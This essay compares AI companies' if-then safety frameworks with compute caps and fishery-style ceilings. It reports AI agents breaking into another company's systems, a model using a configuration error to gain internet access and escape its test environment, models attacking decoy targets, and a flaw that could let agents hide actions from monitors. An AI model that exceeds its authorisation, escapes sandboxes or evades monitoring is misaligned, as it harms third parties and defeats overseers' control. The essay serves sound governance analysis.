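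That was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2024, but it may not hold for later ones. A developer needs a correct limit on how fast abilities can grow, just as the SafeOpt program needed one on how fast its safety score could change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a model could go from harmless to dangerous within a single fourfold step.

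### What the companies' texts require

OpenAI's framework, now in its second version, comes closest to Karnofsky's model. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must protect it against theft during development. In the first two areas, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

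In all three areas, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The commitment is clear, but OpenAI itself writes the standard it must meet to resume development.

Either of two findings would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The first is that OpenAI has an AI agent better than any human research scientist. The second is that AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. Three months at that pace would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace, so the acceleration would be well under way before the company detected it this way.

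Anthropic has a threshold for the same danger but sets it at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 it clarified that this means overall progress in AI abilities, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity would not be enough. The two could differ a lot, for example, if researchers worked twice as fast but still had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

A test of a single model cannot directly measure the pace of a whole field. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible. A forecast can give an earlier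 warning than a test, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a threshold is reached. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that pledge and introduced public roadmaps of safety goals and published reports that estimate the risk from its models. The company later added that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Any company has that freedom, so the addition creates no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

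Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Version 3.0 of its framework has levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the first version, in 2024, the company said that if a model reached the warning level too soon, it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, which allowed it to respond without stopping.

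| Policy | What triggers action | What follows | Does it state a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Thresholds that include a doubled pace of AI progress and the production of novel chemical or biological weapons | Published risk reports and safety roadmaps | The company may pause, but has dropped its general pledge to do so |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in any of three areas | Stronger security at High, with safeguards before release in most areas; safeguards during development at Critical | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
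| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Protection of the weights and safeguards on deployment | Yes, METR counts it among the policies with conditions for halting both development and deployment |

OpenAI's written framework no longer describes everything the company does. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it would revise. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, the company required a safety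 review before a model could advance to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These new rules allow work to continue only after somebody has made a case that it is safe, whereas an if-then commitment allows it to continue unless a test gives a warning.

Other companies' policies vary more. Of the twelve in METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state them for halting development. Amazon and xAI set thresholds and say when they would halt deployment, but not development. NVIDIA does roughly the reverse. Only six of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi) set thresholds, state conditions for both kinds of halt, and say they intend to test models at their full ability. METR assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the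 company dropped its pledge.

Even policies with the same parts can use different baselines to measure danger. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe. OpenAI could not make that argument about its threshold, because its baseline is fixed, but a separate provision lets it relax its safeguards in such a case under certain conditions.

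### Thresholds based on risk

Two models with the same capabilities can pose very different risks. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year ask a model for help with a serious cyberattack, safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and one in ten of the rest succeeds. The model then contributes to one successful attack a year. If ten times as many criminals start using it, it contributes to ten a year, even though its capabilities haven't changed. If the developer then improves the safeguards to stop 99.9 per cent, the number falls back to one.

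Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discussed this problem in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk, such as a cap on how much a model may raise the probability of a certain amount of damage. They considered this more principled than a capability threshold, because capabilities matter mainly because of the harm they might cause. But risk is much harder to estimate. In the example, if each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three, the estimated number of attacks could be 27 times too high or too low.

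Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. The Antarctic krill commission likewise derived its catch limit from an acceptable level of risk. Its scientists had at least a rough model of how krill reproduce, while AI developers have much less information for estimating how many people would misuse an AI model and how often they would succeed.

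In the Seoul promises, the companies agreed to define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable". In practice, most companies set capability thresholds instead and describe their other criteria qualitatively. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not specify an acceptable probability of such harm, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

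Anthropic has moved further towards assessing risk. In its August report, it argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. Assessing risk can account for safeguards and how people use a model, which a capability threshold leaves out. But a judgement such as "unlikely" is hard to compare with a limit. A developer judging its own models may also underestimate the danger, as happened in the simulated tests of a rule for new fisheries, and it has a commercial reason to do so.

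### The limits Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky described work on if-then commitments as experimenting and prototyping. He thought many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also wrote that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready to contain them.

Karnofsky also expected people to overlook some dangers, since a company can set a threshold only for a threat someone has thought of. OpenAI, for example, used to concentrate its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning runs with tools for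 its more capable models. Karnofsky's partial answer is that some safeguards help against many unforeseen threats. Strong protection of the weights, for instance, helps whatever a thief intends to do with the model.

Harms that build up gradually are also a poor fit for if-then commitments. Karnofsky thought people could handle these better by watching for them and reacting, because no single event marks the point at which to stop. In 2025, OpenAI made it a formal rule to set thresholds only for harms that are immediate or that nobody could remedy. It also removed political persuasion from the framework, partly because it thought the problem needed solutions across society. Google DeepMind does have a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI now has a risk tier for it in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets new legal requirements.

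Karnofsky also conceded that he did not expect voluntary promises to stop AI companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international agreements. He also saw that if careful companies kept their promises while reckless ones did not, the reckless ones could take the lead. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that would let a careful company drop its limit in that situation to keep up with its rivals.

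## What have AI developers done when a threshold came near?

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that might seriously help people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show whether its newest model was above or below the ASL-3 threshold, but it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

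### A precaution Anthropic could afford

The main new safeguards were classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also protected the model's weights more strongly, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January to work on the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like that policy. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Anthropic has since called the cost reasonable.

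Later research did not settle whether the danger was real. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have released more powerful models before the trials ended. If Anthropic had waited for proof before adding safeguards, it might still not have added them.

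Anthropic did make the new standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, according to its change log, it amended a footnote about insiders, people who could use their position in the company to steal the weights. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Karnofsky has said that staff disagreed about what the standard required, and that protection against skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but as with northern cod's revised limit, the timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it had to meet it.

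### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

The next threshold, for AI research, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with harmful aims of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than the previous one, Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 that day. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped both that threshold and the promise to pause.

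*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new policies. The table lists the main changes.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required, subject to an escape clause | Required whatever rivals do |
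| Protecting the weights from state-level thieves | Future duty of the company | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, then a dramatic acceleration of progress | Only one, at two years of past progress in a single year |
| Published risk assessment | Summaries of evaluations | Risk reports every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |

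Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so it could not confidently tell other companies and governments that danger had arrived. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards that stronger models would need. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

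Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it publicly. He argued that if Anthropic paused alone, some rivals close behind it would see an opportunity, and that without strong evidence of danger, most people would take the pause for a false alarm. He also thought the old policy had distorted the company's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage Anthropic and do the public little good, so they felt pressure to conclude that it was below. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think they had made unreasonable decisions.

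This last argument deserves weight, especially after the statement about Opus 4.6. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic says no well-established organisations yet exist for broad outside review. They reply that the company could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must seek outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

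### Was it a broken promise?

Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic wrote in the old policy that it was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some critics said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the commitment was binding, and said people had made career decisions because of it.

The main defence is that the policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the first version, in 2023, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition would not have met that condition. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but required Anthropic to also press the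 US government to act.

Anthropic dropped the promise by rewriting the policy, without invoking the clause, before it had declared that any model required a pause. Karnofsky preferred this because he feared that invoking the clause under pressure would teach other companies to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had tied itself to the mast, like Odysseus in Kvamsdal and colleagues' account of harvest control rules. He said he had always expected the policy to change a great deal.

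The critics have a good case about the promise as Anthropic presented it to the public and, by their account, to them. Their case is weaker on the text alone, since anyone who read the footnotes could have found the escape clause. Williams and Freund had thought an actual pause unlikely, and after some initial dismay they concluded that honesty was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But they thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would have the same effect.

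Anthropic has revised the policy three more times. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint about self-assessment. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. It had also reported meeting two goals on its safety roadmap by April. One was only to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

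The promise would probably have mattered before the end of the year. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its remaining AI research threshold, a doubled pace of progress. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, meeting this threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. The old policy had used the same measure for the higher of its two AI research thresholds, which Karnofsky thought people generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve this so soon except by pausing, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

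### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's early decisions resembled what Anthropic did in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, a month after describing how it was preparing to do so, and first treated one as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its framework requires safeguards at that level but not a halt, and OpenAI released the models with added protections.

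A model reaches the stricter Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It introduced stricter security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

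OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra test a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and the release began two days later.

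### Did OpenAI keep to its framework?

In May 2026, OpenAI still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's instruction to halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the framework also requires safeguards that actually "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

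Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends partly on when these duties began. If they began when it decided that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI appears to have met them, because it announced that decision together with its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. This is a natural reading of the text, but it would let a company avoid any halt by delaying the decision until its safeguards were ready.

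On a more cautious reading, the duties began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the threshold. OpenAI seems to have leaned towards this reading, since it tightened Astra's controls that day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework's word is "halt", and OpenAI continued any work that met the new controls.

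That could still be consistent with the framework if the controls announced on 7 August already amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI would then have specified its safeguards almost at once and paused only the work that fell short of them. On 18 August, however, OpenAI said it had defined and begun to implement its stronger security requirements over the weeks since an incident in July. Some training and testing of Astra met the strictest of these requirements, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. If OpenAI was still writing the Critical standard after 7 August, the cautious reading would have required it to stop developing Astra altogether until the standard was finished.

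None of OpenAI's three posts on Astra mentions the instruction to halt or gives a date on which the company finished specifying a Critical standard. The framework had not set out that standard in advance either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that OpenAI described the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record whether OpenAI complied.

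The decision to release Astra is hard to check for a similar reason. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI had other layers of protection. The company also placed decoy targets in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

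These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a figure that Astra needed to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had argued that the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI had published a minimum refusal rate beforehand, readers could have compared it with the 91.5 per cent, though they would still have needed to know whether the test was hard enough.

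Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's longest known stoppages that summer began with an incident rather than a threshold. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately paused work in research clusters where its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise linked the slowdown to a model's escape from its test environment. The pause also covered some of Astra's training,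 although Astra had not been involved in the incident.

The table separates what prompted each decision.

| Date | What prompted it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a written threshold | Added safeguards and released the model |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems | Paused some work with tools at once, and some training for two weeks |
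| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out a written threshold | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls |
| Until 28 August 2026 | The July incident and the evidence about Astra | Held back OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | Paused training of the company's most capable models |

The partial pause of 7 August comes closest of these to a halt required by a threshold set in advance. OpenAI's other stoppages are harder to credit to its framework because the company began them after something had gone wrong or for mixed reasons. They still had practical consequences. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research, and it held back its largest run until it had better evidence about how its models behaved in smaller runs.

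After the July incident, OpenAI also adopted a rule more definite than the instruction to halt. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The rule gives staff a deadline and a default action, whereas the biologists responsible for the delta smelt only had to meet when a warning came. However, OpenAI can still change the rule and judges for itself whether staff have followed it.

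The new precautions did not prevent another incident. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, blocked their internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

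OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but they had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

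OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do, while these incidents also depended on how models tended to behave. If a model stayed below Critical but often exceeded its authorisation, the instruction to halt would not apply, and OpenAI would have to decide on other grounds whether to stop.

When he defended version 3.0, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this kind. OpenAI's actions do not clearly refute him, because the company slowed down largely in response to incidents and released Astra within a month of first suspecting that the model was Critical.

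### What twelve frameworks promise about halting

OpenAI's instruction to halt is among the strongest in the industry, according to Stelling and colleagues. They examined the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit and scored each on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management methods, including those used in aviation and nuclear power. The scoring gave equal weight to four areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions.

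A framework scored 0 per cent if it did not mention the matter, 50 per cent if it covered the matter in moderate detail but left important gaps, and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the initial assessments, and two others checked them for consistency.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 and the lowest was 8. Stelling and colleagues meant the full standard to be demanding, so a low score does not by itself show negligence. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice in the industry on every criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything new.

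One criterion asked whether a company would put development on hold if it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. No company scored above 50 per cent, and eight scored 25 or less. The four that reached 50 each left a different gap:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but was vaguer about deployment.
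- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

These scores involve judgement. METR's comparison listed Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the companies that state conditions for halting development, yet Stelling and colleagues scored xAI higher than Google DeepMind. METR recorded whether a policy stated a condition, while Stelling and colleagues judged how clear and binding it was. Even so, it is odd that xAI's heavily qualified sentence scored as high as OpenAI's. The general finding does not depend on xAI's score, and the result would look worse if xAI were excluded. The study also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score reflects a promise the company has since dropped.

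On the whole, the companies did much better at explaining who will decide whether to stop than at explaining what would oblige them to stop. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to in its framework. In the Astra case, OpenAI took many precautions that its framework did not specify, but it is unclear whether it carried out the halt that the framework did specify.

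### Should companies honour thresholds nobody wrote?

Some people who worry about AI risk think today's thresholds are too lenient because everyone has grown used to stronger models. They propose "retroactive" commitments, in which a company asks what a careful person in 2020 would have listed as reasons to stop, then acts as if it had promised at the time to stop for those reasons. Such a person might have listed an AI that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. Supporters argue that models have now met, or nearly met, several such conditions. They want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

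The proposal addresses a real problem, because people often adjust to a danger as it approaches, and a company that writes its thresholds late can set them just above what its models already do. Stelling and colleagues mention an example from xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the next month, omitted those thresholds.

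Conditions that nobody wrote down beforehand are much weaker evidence, because people propose them already knowing what happened. Suppose a careful person in 2020 could have listed twenty alarming signs, and twelve have since appeared. A critic who now remembers five of the twelve can honestly say that AI has met every condition, while a defender who remembers five of the other eight can honestly say that it has met none.

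A condition may also have been a poor guide to danger. Somebody in 2020 might well have chosen the condition that a model passes most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic's models later passed most such tests, and a large trial still could not show whether they were dangerous. Supporters can fairly reply that a company should respond when a model looks possibly dangerous, without waiting for certainty. But the response could be further tests or extra safeguards, as at Anthropic in 2025, rather than a general halt. A pause until safety researchers agree could also last indefinitely, since they disagree about both the danger and the remedies.

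The argument is stronger when the old condition describes something close to the harm. In 2020, many lists of conditions would probably have included an AI escaping a test and breaking into another company's computers, and few people would now call that a poor indicator of danger. When this happened, OpenAI paused some of its training, but only for weeks, and it decided for itself when to resume.

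A narrower version of the idea would not require guessing what anyone would have written. A company that replaced a published threshold could keep testing its models against the old one for a time and publish both results. Readers could then see whether a model had crossed the old threshold and judge the company's reasons for changing it. For Anthropic, this would have meant continuing to report whether each new model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

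## How does a ceiling differ from permission until a warning?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself, whereas every member of the krill commission must agree before the trigger level can be raised. The two designs also differ in other ways, which are easiest to see in a fishery that could use either.

Suppose a fish stock is 40,000 tonnes and managers never want it to fall below 20,000. Under a ceiling, boats may take 3,000 tonnes a year. Under permission until a warning, they may take as much as they like, say 8,000 tonnes a year, until a survey finds fewer than 25,000 tonnes in the sea. Then the survey ship breaks down, and there are no surveys for three years. If we ignore growth in the stock, boats under the ceiling take 9,000 tonnes in that time and leave 31,000. Boats under permission until a warning take 24,000 and leave 16,000, which is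 below the managers' minimum even though every boat followed the rules.

| | Ceiling | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Pressure on the system, such as tonnes caught or computation used in training | Nothing until a model has a stated capability |
| Default when evidence is missing | The ceiling stays where it is | Development continues |
| Who must prove what | Whoever wants a higher ceiling must show that it is safe | Testers must find signs that the model is dangerous |
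| Effect of a failed measurement | The ceiling still applies, though it may be too high | The threshold may never trigger |
| Who may change it | Usually a government or commission | Usually the company it binds |

Managers can enforce a ceiling by measuring only what people do. The krill fishery, for example, could close almost exactly on time because managers just had to count the catch. But a developer applying an if-then commitment has to measure the model itself. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, or the model hides one, the "then" part never takes effect and the developer continues in good faith.

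A ceiling can still be set at the wrong level. If the stock had really been 25,000 tonnes at the start, the same catch of 9,000 would also have left 16,000. A ceiling also fails if people lie about what they do, as the Soviet Union did about its whaling. And if managers recalculate the ceiling from each new survey, as under a harvest control rule, an overestimate of the stock raises it.

Missing evidence also harms different people under each design. Under a ceiling, fishing crews may give up fish they could safely have caught. Under an if-then commitment, the developer loses nothing, and the people the model might harm bear the risk. Companies have sometimes narrowed this difference by acting when they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI did in 2026. But they still needed tests good enough to make them doubt that the model was below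 the threshold.

### Caps on training computation

Several people have proposed a ceiling on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Miotti and Wasil drafted an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). A more detailed version comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

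The draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. A separate cap of 10²³ applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. People have already downloaded many of those models, so governments cannot stop their use, but they could try to prevent large improvements.

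The krill commission set its limit while catches were still low, whereas this cap would force AI developers to use less computation than they already do. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about three times as many operations as the cap would allow.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer does know roughly how much computation it plans to use. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need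 about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret run on an unmonitored cluster would be very slow.

The band between the two thresholds resembles bounded adaptive management. Governments could test the models trained there to see whether dangerous abilities were appearing with less computation than before, and move the thresholds accordingly. A technical body could also permit larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

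Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows which number is right. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) gives an example with a cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's, and a limit on how fast anyone may run a model.

The review also found disagreement about which computation to count. Some people would count only a model's initial training, while others would include later training and the computation used to run the model. A developer could evade a narrow definition by training a huge model, using its answers to train a small one, and reporting only the small model's training. Aguirre therefore counts the computation behind both models.

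### When algorithms improve

The main objection to such caps is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. A cap fixed at 10²⁴ would therefore allow more capable models every year.

Toh and Jain (2026) conclude in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that computation should set "a floor, not a ceiling" when regulators sort models into tiers of access. They mean that a lot of computation is a good reason to put a model in a stricter tier, but little computation does not show that it belongs in a looser one.

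Governments can lower the cap in response. The table shows how far they would have to lower it to keep abilities constant if the estimate held, and how long 16 H100s would take to reach the lower cap.

| Years after the start | Cap needed (operations) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

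After four years, a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor could break the cap in just over a week. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

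For these reasons the draft also bans research into better training methods. Inspectors would check that approved runs used only techniques on a permitted list, and governments would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find secret work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Research would still be much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can have an idea without a data centre.

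Governments would also have to agree on each lasting cut. The head of the draft's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting cut as well as an increase. A similar rule has preserved the krill trigger level, but that limit is set in tonnes and allows the same catch every year. A fixed cap on computation becomes looser as algorithms improve, so a deadlock would favour whoever wanted more capable models. Lowering the cap is a good response to slow improvement in algorithms, but it probably works for only a few years unless governments can also restrain algorithmic research.

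### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular prohibition, but its examples include bans on letting an AI decide on a nuclear launch and on building an AI that can copy itself without explicit human permission.

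An army can leave launch decisions to humans without testing any AI, but a developer can obey the ban on self-copying AI only if it can tell whether its model can copy itself. If its tests miss that ability, the developer crosses the red line without knowing, just as it would miss a capability threshold.

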